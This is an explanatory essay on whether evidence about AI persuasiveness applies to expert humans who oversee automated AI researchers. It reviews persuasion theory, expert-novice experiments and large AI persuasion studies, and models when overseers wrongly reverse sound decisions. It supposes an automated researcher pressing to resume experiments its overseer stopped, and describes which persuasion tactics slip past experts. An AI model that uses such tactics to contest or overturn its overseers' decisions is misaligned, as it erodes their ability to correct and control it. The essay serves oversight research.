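# Whether findings on AI persuasion apply to expert research overseers

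## The question and how persuasion is measured

An automated researcher is an AI system that proposes, runs or interprets research with some independence. Its overseer is a human expert with authority to approve, redirect or stop that work. Suppose an automated researcher has spent three weeks on a new way of training language models to be honest. The overseer suspects from the results that the gains come from a flaw in the test, and stops the experiments. The automated researcher argues in writing that they should resume. It gives a dozen reasons, cites earlier papers, reanalyses its data and asks for two more days of computing time. A reversal occurs when an overseer changes an earlier research decision after hearing the AI's case.

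Language models can change ordinary people's opinions in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that they now do this better than champion debaters and professional fundraisers. The people persuaded were online survey participants, mostly discussing public policy. Experts hearing arguments about decisions in their own field are in a different position, so the finding may or may not apply to them.

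### Why overseers will hear more arguments

AI already does a good deal of the work inside the companies that build it. By mid-August 2026, the research organisation at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was using 3.1 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labour, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor. By October, OpenAI's agents were finishing without help 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), which cautions that researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate. At Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, Claude led 26% of AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading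 means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision.

OpenAI reported that its staff still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale or pause a system. OpenAI researchers interviewed for the November figures still found fault with the agents' research judgement. So overseers have reasons to overrule agents, and agents produce more and more material they could use to contest the decision. A mild version of this exchange already happens. In an Anthropic account relayed by The Rundown AI, Claude diagnosed a broken pipeline, repaired and tested it, and then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix.

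Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, expect the human role to shrink further. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, and write about alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. They suggest that at a late stage of automation, human researchers will resemble a funding body that evaluates the outputs of a grant. They distinguish crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on what counts as success, from fuzzy ones, where they may not. They place deciding whether a research direction deserves more resources in the worst group of fuzzy tasks, those on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They also expect training on human feedback to push AI research towards whatever people approve of, so that the remaining mistakes are the ones reviewers are least likely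 to catch. These problems can arise even if the AI does not intend to deceive anyone. Hackenburg and colleagues also raise the possibility that a misaligned system could use persuasion on the people who audit it.

Some disputes never reach this point because a test settles them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had automated researchers propose and test training methods to reduce ten known faults in language models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers. The study judged methods by their scores on public benchmarks, so nobody had to be persuaded that they worked. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. The stopped experiments in the opening case are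 that kind of research, since the dispute is about whether the benchmark itself can be trusted.

### Three hypotheses

Experts might be harder to persuade than the public because they know their field, have seen bad arguments in it before, and can check what they hear. They might be persuaded by an AI about as often as anyone else. Or they might be persuaded more often than they think they are.

Experts could be either more resistant to AI persuasion than the public or just as easily swayed. In both cases they could also be overconfident, meaning that they yield more often than they think they do. In a made-up example, an AI's argument moves 40 in every 100 members of the public, and experts expect it to move only 5 in 100 experts. If it moves 20 in 100 experts, they are more resistant than the public but still overconfident. If it moves 40, they are as easily swayed as the public and even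 more overconfident.

It follows that asking experts how persuadable they are cannot decide between greater resistance and equal sway, because an overconfident expert gives the same reassuring answer in both cases. Overconfidence also matters for safeguards. An overseer who expects to be swayed can ask a colleague to read the AI's case, or wait a day before answering it. An overseer who expects to hold firm has little reason to do either. (Experts could also turn out to be easier to move than the public, at least by sound technical arguments that a layperson could not follow.)

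### Effects, compliance and moderators

Most of the opinion research uses some version of one design. In the policy experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, participants rated their agreement with a stance on British policy from 0 to 100, held a text conversation with a persuader, and then rated the stance again. A control group gave the same ratings but chatted with an AI about a neutral topic in between. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average opinions afterward. If both groups start at an average of 50, and the persuasion group ends at 60 while the control group ends at 51, the effect is 9 percentage points. Without the control group, a researcher would attribute all 10 points to the argument, including the 1 point of drift that comes from asking people the same question twice. The first rating lets the researcher adjust for people's initial opinions, which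 makes the estimate more precise. Some studies divide the effect by the standard deviation of people's answers so that results on different scales can be compared.

An overseer's decision changes only when they change sides, and an average effect is a poor measure of how often that happens. An overseer who goes from 95% to 60% sure that the experiments should stay stopped still keeps them stopped, while one who goes from 52% to 48% restarts them. A 9-point average effect could come from everyone moving a little or from a few people changing sides completely. Hackenburg and colleagues also counted how many people who opposed a stance ended up supporting it, which is closer to measuring whether an overseer would reverse a decision.

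Where a question has a right answer, researchers often report a compliance rate instead, which is the share of answers that match what the persuader argued for. This includes answers people would have given anyway. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, gave people a quiz with two possible answers to each question. In one condition, the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the right answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the wrong answer to the others. Compliance was 88.6% when Claude argued for the right answer and 45.7% when it argued for the wrong one. Most of that difference came from what the quiz takers already knew, so it doesn't mean that Claude was about twice as persuasive when it argued for the right answer. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Compared with them, Claude raised accuracy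 by 12.2 points when it argued for the right answer and lowered it by 15.1 points when it argued for the wrong one. The paper scores accuracy separately from compliance, and the two do not match exactly.

Studies also measure persuasion in other ways. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pools seven studies whose outcomes ranged from attitude change and policy support to people's own ratings of how effective a message was. Those ratings may overstate real influence, because people can easily call a message convincing without acting on it.

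A moderator is a trait of the person or the setting that makes an effect larger or smaller. The most important one here is topic knowledge. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less). The lead could shrink because knowledgeable people resist the AI better or because human persuaders do relatively well with them, and we can't tell which from the lead alone. Knowledge also varies less within a sample of the public than between the public and a specialist, so applying even a clear trend to an overseer would mean extrapolating far beyond the sample.

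### When an overseer should yield

If the overseer stopped the experiments after misreading a graph, and the automated researcher points this out, the overseer ought to reverse the decision, so a change of mind is not harmful in itself. The relevant measure is discernment, which is how much more often a person yields to correct arguments than to incorrect ones. In a research dispute, the AI's argument for a reversal is incorrect when the original decision was sound. A decision is sound if it was right on the evidence available, even if the AI disputes it.

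Compliance rates are a poor measure of discernment. In the quiz, compliance with Claude was about 43 percentage points higher when it argued for the right answer than when it argued for a wrong one. But if a group had ignored Claude and answered like the people who took the quiz alone, their answers would still have matched its advice 70.2% of the time when the advice was correct and 29.8% of the time when it was incorrect, a gap of 40 points. To measure discernment, a researcher has to record people's answers before they hear the argument and then count how many answers change.

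The public's discernment may not be high. In the policy conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. These findings are only about individual claims. Policy questions have no agreed right answer, so the experiments cannot show how often people gave up a correct conclusion for a wrong one.

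An overseer who accepts correct arguments more often than incorrect ones can still end up with fewer correct decisions than if they had ignored the arguments. Suppose an overseer reads an AI's arguments against 100 decisions, 80 of which were correct. The overseer reverses 70% of the wrong decisions and 20% of the correct ones, and so is 3.5 times as likely to accept a correct argument as an incorrect one. These reversals fix 14 decisions and spoil 16, so the number of correct decisions falls from 80 to 78.

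In general, let *p* be the share of disputed decisions that were sound, *w* the rate at which the overseer reverses wrong decisions, and *r* the rate for sound ones. Argument repairs a fraction (1 − *p*)*w* of all the disputed decisions and spoils a fraction *pr*, so it helps only if

(1 − *p*)*w* > *pr*.

This rearranges to *w*/*r* > *p*/(1 − *p*), which means the overseer's preference for correct arguments has to exceed the odds that a disputed decision was sound. If 80 decisions in 100 are sound, those odds are 4 to 1, and a ratio of 3.5 is too low. If *p* = 0.5, the odds are even, and the same overseer corrects 35 decisions out of 100 and spoils 10, which raises the number of correct ones from 50 to 75. At these reversal rates, the overseer breaks even when *p* is about 0.78.

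Yielding less often by the same proportion in every case shrinks a loss or a gain but does not turn one into the other. Suppose experts yield half as often as the public, whether or not the AI is right. If 80 of their 100 decisions are sound, they repair 7 unsound decisions and spoil 8 sound ones, so they lose one correct decision, compared with two for the first overseer. They also gain half as much when the AI is worth listening to. Only a higher ratio of *w* to *r* turns the loss into a gain, so a finding that experts resist AI persuasion would not by itself show that they oversee well.

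The value of *p* depends partly on which decisions the AI disputes. An AI that objects only when it has found a real mistake lowers *p* and makes its objections more worth hearing, while one that contests every refusal leaves *p* at the overseer's ordinary success rate. If that rate is 95% and the overseer still reverses 70% of wrong decisions, argument helps only if the overseer reverses fewer than about 3.7% of correct ones.

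These calculations all assume that spoiling a decision does as much harm as repairing one does good. If it does *k* times as much, the condition becomes (1 − *p*)*w* > *kpr*, and the gain at *p* = 0.5 vanishes once *k* reaches 3.5. Wrongly resuming a harmless experiment wastes some computing time, but wrongly resuming one that teaches a model to hide its reasoning could do far more harm.

### Six respects in which a study can differ from oversight

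How well a persuasion study's findings apply to overseers depends on how closely the study resembles their situation. The two can differ in six ways: persuader, audience, subject matter, setting, incentives and outcome measured. The table compares the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues with the opening case.

| Respect | Opinion experiments | Oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Persuader | A model under instructions to argue one side; participants do not know whether it is human | An AI defending its own work, and known to be an AI |
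| Audience | Online survey participants | An expert in the field |
| Subject matter | Mostly public policy | A technical judgement, which later evidence may prove right or wrong |
| Setting | A text chat between strangers, typically 10 to 14 minutes long | A written exchange within a long working relationship, with data and colleagues at hand |
| Incentives | About £12 an hour, whatever the participant concludes | The overseer's results, deadlines and reputation |
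| Outcome measured | A rating from 0 to 100, or a donation out of £1 | A reversal, for better or worse |

These differences do not all have the same effect. An overseer can rerun the analysis before replying, whereas Liu and colleagues barred their quiz takers from searching the web or using AI tools. That should help the overseer if there is time, but someone supervising several agents at once may have little. The quiz takers' only stake in their answers was the money they earned for correct ones. An overseer wants to be right, but may also want the project to succeed, which favours granting the AI's request, or may dislike reversing an announced decision, which favours refusing it.

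How long a persuasive effect has to last depends on the outcome measured. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned their participants again five to ten months later, most of the AI's effect on opinion had gone. That is somewhat reassuring for an election a year away, but if an overseer is persuaded to restart an experiment, its two days of computing time are used up even if the overseer changes their mind months later.

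## What persuasion theory and expert–novice experiments predict

Psychologists developed theories of who is easy to persuade long before language models could argue. Three of the best known predict that knowledge makes a person harder to persuade with some arguments and easier to persuade with others. So none of the three predicts that experts are always harder to persuade than the public, or that they are persuaded just as often.

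### Scrutiny and cues

The elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed around 1980, starts from how much thought a person gives to an argument. Elaboration means working through it: comparing its claims with what one already knows and looking for objections. People do this when they are able to, which takes knowledge and time, and when they want to, usually because the outcome matters to them. They then respond to the quality of the argument. Otherwise they rely on cues, such as the length of the text or the reputation of its author. Most people do some of each. (Some also enjoy hard thinking more than others, a trait that psychologists call need for cognition and that comes up again with the experiments on political opinions.)

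The model has no official formula, but a weighted average captures its main prediction. Suppose an argument's content would move a fully attentive reader by *q* points, and its cues alone would move an inattentive one by *c* points. A reader who gives the argument a share *a* of full scrutiny then moves by

*aq* + (1 − *a*)*c*.

Suppose *q* is 20 for a strong argument and −5 for a weak one, whose flaws give a careful reader reasons to disagree, and the cues are worth 10 points in both cases. A layperson with *a* = 0.2 moves 12 points on the strong argument and 7 on the weak one. An expert with *a* = 0.8 moves 18 points on the strong argument and 2 points away from the weak one. The gap between strong and weak arguments is therefore 5 points for the layperson and 20 for the expert. But an experiment with equal numbers of strong and weak arguments would report average effects of 9.5 points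 for laypeople and 8 for experts, and its readers could easily conclude that expertise makes little difference.

Experts may not scrutinize an argument even when they know enough to do so. An overseer who has to answer reports from six agents in one morning, for example, may examine none of them closely. Experts can also use their knowledge to defend a view they want to keep, because it helps them find objections to sound arguments as well as unsound ones.

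Researchers using this model usually sort arguments into strong and weak by asking test readers to think about them carefully and noting whether their thoughts are favourable. A false argument therefore counts as strong if the test readers don't notice the flaw.

### Taking in a message and yielding to it

William McGuire's model, from 1968, splits persuasion into two steps. A person must take in the message, by attending to it and understanding it, and must then yield to it. Chaiken (1980) noted that much persuasion research assumed that the source, the message and the audience all affect opinions through one of these two steps, and Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) count the model among the field's milestones. The chance that someone changes their mind is the product of two chances:

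P(change) = P(reception) × P(yielding).

Knowledge raises the chance of reception and lowers the chance of yielding. The table uses invented numbers for three readers, who yield to 70%, 50% and 20% of the messages they understand.

| Message | Layperson | Science graduate | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 90% × 70% = 63% | 95% × 50% = 48% | 100% × 20% = 20% |
| Moderately technical | 20% × 70% = 14% | 70% × 50% = 35% | 95% × 20% = 19% |
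| Dense and technical | 2% × 70% = 1% | 20% × 50% = 10% | 90% × 20% = 18% |

The plain message is most likely to persuade the layperson, the moderately technical one the graduate, and the dense one the specialist. The specialist's chance of changing their mind hardly varies across the three messages. The dense argument persuades the specialist more than the layperson because the layperson can't follow it.

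In a simple model, who is most persuadable depends on how much expertise reduces yielding. Suppose knowledge *k* runs from 0 to 1, the chance of reception is *k*, and the chance of yielding is 1 − *bk*, where *b* is the share of yielding that full expertise removes. The chance of persuasion is the product, *k* − *bk*², which is largest at *k* = 1/(2*b*). If full expertise removes all yielding (*b* = 1), people halfway up the scale are the most persuadable. If it removes half or less, specialists are the most persuadable.

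An overseer's position on this scale can change with the topic. Someone who has trained language models for ten years is a specialist when an automated researcher argues about learning rates. But if the case for resuming the stopped experiments rests on an unfamiliar branch of statistics, the same person is closer to the science graduate, who can follow the argument but can think of few objections to it.

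### Weighing an argument as evidence

A Bayesian account treats an argument as evidence that should shift a belief by a specific amount. A person's odds on a claim after hearing the argument should equal their earlier odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the argument is to appear if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose a layperson thinks it 60% likely that the gains in the stopped experiments come from a flawed test, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. The automated researcher's reanalysis means little to them, and they treat its result as 1.5 times more likely if the gains are real than if they are spurious. Their odds fall to 1 to 1, or 50%. An expert is 95% sure of the flaw, which is odds of 19 to 1, but recognises that real gains would pass the reanalysis ten times as often as spurious ones, so their odds fall to 1.9 to 1, or 66%. The expert has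 moved 29 points and the layperson 10, but the expert still keeps the experiments stopped. If the expert had started at 80%, the same evidence would have taken them to 29%, and they would have reversed the decision.

Firmer beliefs reduce how much people change their minds, while being better at evaluating evidence can increase it. Which effect is larger depends on how firm the beliefs are and how good the evidence is.

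The likelihood ratio also depends on who is arguing. If a persuader can write an equally impressive case for a true conclusion and a false one, the impressiveness has a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't change anyone's beliefs. Only the parts that the reader can check are evidence. Researchers learned what a convincing paper looks like by reading the work of human colleagues, who usually find it harder to argue convincingly for something false. An overseer who applies the same standard to a model that can easily do so will become too confident in the model's conclusions.

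### Irrelevant neuroscience

Experiments without AI can test some of these predictions. Most compare how people with more and less training rate reasoning to which researchers have added something that does not improve it.

Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008), in *The seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, gave participants short accounts of psychological findings, each with a good or bad explanation to rate from −3 to +3. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to another point of view and project their own knowledge onto others. The bad one only restated the finding by saying that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. Some participants saw versions that also said brain scans link the effect to frontal lobe circuits, which explains nothing further.

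The participants were 81 novices, 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts. All three groups preferred the good explanations. The irrelevant neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying to the novices and the students, but not to the experts, who rated good explanations lower when they contained it. Taking the class had not protected the students, though the group was small. Weisberg and colleagues tested each group in a separate experiment, so they did not directly measure how the effect changes with expertise. Discover's *Critiquing a Classic* called the paper great but warned that people are also drawn to results that confirm what they already believed.

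Other researchers have mostly replicated the effect in laypeople. Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) ran four experiments with 385 college students. In the first, irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings of both good and bad explanations, while brain images had no further effect. Several studies, including Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins's *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (2015), ruled out the extra length of the neuroscience explanations as the cause. But Lonergan, Nagel and colleagues (2023), in *The Effects of Reductive Explanations, Scientific Topic, and Political Attitudes*, tested the broader claim that people prefer explanations with jargon from a more basic science, and could not replicate it in three preregistered studies.

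*Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct test of expertise. It cites a meta-analysis of 60 experiments, with about 13,800 participants, that found a mild effect among laypeople. In the paper's own online study, 430 people at six levels of expertise, from no high-school diploma to neuroscience postdocs and professors, rated explanations from the original set. Irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings at the lower levels, and the effect shrank as expertise rose. The experts gave bad explanations lower ratings when irrelevant neuroscience was included.

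But the experts were not measurably better at telling good explanations from bad ones. Across all participants, good explanations averaged 0.89 and bad ones 0.20 on the seven-point scale, and this gap did not change significantly with expertise. Some experts with years in academia gave two or three points, out of a maximum of three, to explanations that merely repeated the result. The study may have been too small to detect a modest advantage, since Väth and colleagues had hoped for 1,000 participants and recruited only 84 with a doctorate or a post in neuroscience or a related field. For *Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?*, Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2019) recruited 580 people with graduate-level training in six sciences and philosophy. Väth and colleagues report that the experts in that study averaged 1.53 for good explanations and −0.66 for bad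 ones, a much wider gap.

The elaboration likelihood model predicts that experts rely less on cues and respond more to argument quality. The neuroscience experiments support the first prediction but leave the second in doubt. An overseer who isn't swayed by irrelevant citations might still accept a circular argument that has none.

### Meaningless mathematics

Expertise in one field may not help readers judge research when material from another field has been added to it. Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, recruited 200 American adults with postgraduate degrees through an online labour market and asked them to rate research from 0 to 100 based on its abstract. One abstract was about food sharing among foragers in the Torres Strait, and the other was about how a criminal record affects job seekers. Eriksson added a sentence with an equation to one abstract, chosen at random. The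 equation came from an unrelated paper on reaction times and made no sense in either abstract.

Adding the equation to an abstract raised its rating by 4.7 points on average. Participants with degrees in mathematics, science or technology rated the abstract with the equation 1.3 points lower than the one without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those with degrees in the humanities or social science rated it 6.6 points higher, and those with other degrees, such as education, rated it 13.9 points higher. Only 16 participants had medical degrees, and their ratings showed no clear effect.

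Both abstracts were social science, so the equation impressed even the people whose training was closest to the subject. Experience reading research didn't help either, since the effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100.

The sample limits what one can conclude about professional researchers, since 88% of participants had a master's degree rather than a doctorate. Eriksson also points out that something other than mathematical training might distinguish the groups. Still, the result is hard to explain with McGuire's model. The equation meant nothing in that context, so there was no message to take in. Ratings rose anyway, as one would expect if readers who cannot evaluate an equation treat its presence as a sign of quality.

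Overseers could face the same problem whenever an automated researcher's argument draws on a field outside their own. A model can cite causal inference, measure theory and cognitive psychology in one memo, and few overseers know all three.

### Famous names on mathematical arguments

Mathematics should be the hardest field in which to find such effects, because a proof works or fails regardless of who wrote it. *How mathematicians obtain conviction*, by Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos, describes the standard view that mathematicians become certain through deduction, not through examples or authority.

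*The Effect of Authority on the Persuasiveness of Mathematical Arguments* (Inglis and Mejia-Ramos, 2009) tested the influence of authority in three experiments with a total of 475 research mathematicians. The participants read arguments and reported how persuaded they were, from 0 to 100%. For each argument, about half of the participants, chosen at random, learned who had written it.

The first argument, an informal one by the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers, was that the decimal expansion of pi probably contains a million sevens in a row, because its digits behave as if they were random. The second, by J. E. Littlewood, offered a picture as the only proof needed of a theorem about fixed points. The third was a formal proof from an undergraduate textbook, replaced in the second experiment by a harder one by George Pólya. The table gives the mathematicians' average ratings without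 and with the author's name.

| Argument | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowers, informal | 35.8 → 45.9 | 27.8 → 40.0 | 24.2 → 35.8 |
| Littlewood, picture | 36.1 → 53.4 | 39.8 → 63.5 | 36.2 → 47.6 |
| Formal proof | 82.2 → 80.3 | 78.7 → 78.7 | 90.4 → 83.9 |

A famous name raised ratings of the informal argument and the picture by 10 to 24 points, but had no significant effect on ratings of the formal proofs. In the third experiment, the researchers told participants to use only the information in the argument, and the names still raised ratings. Inglis and Mejia-Ramos conclude that an author's reputation matters only when the argument leaves the reader in doubt. They expect reputation to matter for formal proofs too if the proofs are extremely hard or the reader has little time, but they did not test this. The second and third experiments replicate the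 first, though the same two researchers ran all three.

The first experiment also included 194 undergraduates, but Littlewood's name did not make the picture more persuasive to them. They rated it 40.8 without the name and 34.3 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Of the 36 students who commented on the picture, 13 objected that a picture is not a proof, compared with 2 of the 35 researchers who commented. Twelve researchers, and no students, discussed how close the picture came to a proof. Apparently, many students applied a simple rule that a picture is not a proof, while the experts' more flexible standards left them less certain and so more open to influence from the name. The students' greater resistance was not a sign of better judgement, because the theorem is true.

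It can be reasonable to give weight to an author's name. Kruglanski and Thompson propose that persuasion has a single route, in which people treat cues and arguments alike as evidence, and the mathematicians' ratings fit that idea. One mathematician explained that a reputable mathematician would presumably mention any convincing counterargument. This is sound Bayesian reasoning if the author would in fact mention it. An overseer has less reason to assume that an AI defending its own work would do the same, particularly if its training rewarded it for winning approval.

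Mathematicians can disagree about whether a proof is valid even when no famous name is attached to it. In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) showed 109 research mathematicians a purported proof in undergraduate calculus. The mathematicians disagreed substantially about its validity, and applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. Those who rejected the proof were more confident than those who accepted it.

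Many of the mathematicians who asked for the results of the authority experiments were surprised by them. That is a small point in favour of the overconfidence hypothesis, although being surprised at one's colleagues is different from misjudging oneself. (Studies of self-knowledge test this more directly, including with anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant starting number on professionals' estimates.)

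### Wrong arguments that an expert cannot fault in time

The best-supported prediction is that experts discount irrelevant material from their own field. It does not extend to material from other fields, or to cases where the argument leaves them unsure. The evidence is mixed on whether experts respond more than novices to the quality of an argument. McGuire's prediction that people with moderate knowledge can be the easiest to persuade remains open, because none of these experiments varied how hard a message was to understand and then measured who changed their mind.

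The flaws in the neuroscience and mathematics experiments were also easy to find. An expert can spot a circular explanation or a meaningless equation within a minute. If the automated researcher's reanalysis instead contained a subtle error, such as paraphrased test questions that had leaked into the training data, an overseer with an hour to review it would not have the two days needed to find the error.

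The theories make different predictions about an overseer who looks for flaws in an unsound argument and finds none. In the elaboration likelihood model, the argument persuades the overseer as much as a sound one would, and more than it would persuade a layperson. In McGuire's model, the overseer fully understands the argument but, as an expert, is still less inclined to yield, so they may remain unconvinced without being able to say what is wrong. In the Bayesian account, the outcome depends on how often the overseer thinks such arguments turn out to be false. An overseer who has seen several of the AI's seemingly flawless analyses later proved wrong will discount the next one, while an overseer without that experience may trust it as they would a careful colleague's work.

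If overseers cannot tell these arguments from sound ones, they are as likely to reverse a correct decision as a wrong one, so *w* equals *r* in the earlier inequality. Listening to the AI then improves their decisions only if more than half of the disputed ones were initially wrong.

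## Experiments on political and policy opinions

The largest experiments on AI persuasion are about politics and public policy. They test the public, not experts, but they show how an AI changes minds, which helps in judging whether expertise would make people harder to persuade. Some also compare people who know more about an issue with people who know less.

### Tailoring arguments to the listener

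An automated researcher that has worked with one overseer for months would know which kinds of evidence that overseer tends to accept. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested a much simpler kind of tailoring. In the experiment, 900 people each debated either another participant or GPT-4, an OpenAI model, on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Participants rated their agreement with a proposition from 1 to 5, were then assigned a side regardless of their own view, debated for ten minutes, and rated the proposition again. Half of the opponents, human and AI, had a short profile of the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

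Participants' odds of agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher when the opponent was GPT-4 with the profile than in debates between two people who had no profiles. Odds of 1.812 to 1 mean that when one opponent was more persuasive than the other, it was GPT-4 about 64% of the time. Without the profile, GPT-4's odds were 21.9% higher than a human's, and the odds for humans with profiles were 15.7% lower than for humans without them, but both differences could be due to chance.

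The paper first reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with the profile than without it. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, found a calculation error behind that claim. The corrected difference in odds is 48.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.9% to 127.6%, which includes zero. GPT-4 with the profile beat human debaters, but the experiment can't show that the profile was the reason.

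In every condition except that one, participants tended to move towards the side they had just argued, even though the software had assigned it. An overseer who writes out the reasons for stopping an experiment may become more confident in the decision in the same way, whether or not the reasons are good.

A far larger project found little benefit from personalization. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers tried giving the model the person's initial opinion and reasons, training it on personalized conversations, and using a second model to pick the reply most likely to persuade that person. On average, personalization added 0.43 percentage points to the persuasive effect, and no method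 added more than 1 point.

The model's instructions mattered more. A model told only to be as persuasive as it could moved opinions by 8.34 points on average. Telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence raised this to 10.60, the best result of the eight strategies tested. Two techniques used by political campaigners, moral reframing (recasting an argument in terms of the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (drawing out the listener's experiences), did worse than the basic instruction.

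*How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) describes other research in which neither customized messages nor long conversations worked better than a single basic argument. The 2025 experiments had the same result for customization but not for conversation. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, and with GPT-4.5 it was 52% more persuasive. So it is unclear whether an overseer would be safer reading the AI's case once than discussing it with the AI.

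Tailoring can even weaken an argument. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) gave 407 British adults a fictional decision about a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting aside a budget for the project's risks. Participants approved or rejected the budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then questioned an AI assistant, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and decided again.

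The assistant was most persuasive when its tone was neutral and it didn't refer to the participant's background. Confidence in the experts fell about 7 points less when the assistant explained the same arguments through the participant's job, studies or hobbies, and the effect was similar when it added praise and emojis. When it did both, it was about as persuasive as the neutral, impersonal version.

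None of this had a detectable effect on decisions. Depending on the version, between 54% and 60% of the people who had approved the budget rejected it after talking to the assistant. Only 9.5% of those who had rejected it switched to approval. Everyone talked to an assistant, so Yazan and colleagues can't say how many people would have changed their minds simply by thinking again. Neither side was right, and participants had nothing to lose. Still, some oversight is similar, as when a manager makes a decision on the advice of specialists and then hears an AI dispute that advice.

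These studies suggest that tailoring arguments to a person's demographics or hobbies matters little. But none gave the AI a long record of the technical arguments a particular person had accepted or rejected, which an automated researcher would have.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

Until 2025, researchers had found no consistent difference between human and AI persuaders. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, which covers work up to May of that year, estimates the average difference at 0.02 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero. Individual results varied widely, and many came from older models such as GPT-3.

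The 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues used newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and compared them with stronger human persuaders. Its four experiments included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the three experiments on policy opinions, the models used the facts-and-evidence strategy that had worked best in 2025. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinions relative to a control group, and how much further the AI moved them.

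| Human persuaders | Who they were | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 online survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 fundraisers, typically with about 10,000 conversations behind them | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 people who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition | 8.3 | 4.6 |
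| Coached elite debaters | 43 of the same debaters after eight hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the policy issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The researchers coached them using a tool that let them practise against the AI, read its instructions, and see both how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person and what the AI would have said at any point. Their effect was 1.0 point larger with coaching, a difference that could be due to chance. Their deficit relative to the AI in the same experiment shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1. None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was higher than the AI's average.

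The AI was also better at getting people to change sides. Among people who initially opposed a stance, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the groups of humans. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI raised donations by an average of 21 pence compared with a control conversation, and professional canvassers raised them by about 7 pence.

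The AI normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while elite debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed in one condition, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Its usual advantage therefore seems to come from how much it can write.

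### Why more claims persuade more

Hackenburg and colleagues think the important quantity is claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 such claims and the restricted one about 12. Across the 13 human and AI conditions in the first two experiments, claim density accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect and was more closely related to persuasion than word count was. When the restriction took effect, people's ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points each, while ratings of how well it understood them fell by only 7.

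The 2025 experiments show a similar pattern, in which each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. PsyPost describes another study, led by Lin, in which chatbots lost more than half their persuasive power when researchers barred them from using facts and evidence.

Claim density probably isn't the whole explanation. Coached debaters went from about three claims per conversation to between four and five. The restricted AI made more than twice as many and persuaded people no better. The restriction also changed the length, speed and content of the messages, so it doesn't isolate the effect of claim density.

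In the 2026 study, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and inaccurate claims were just as strongly associated with participants feeling they had learned a lot. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims.

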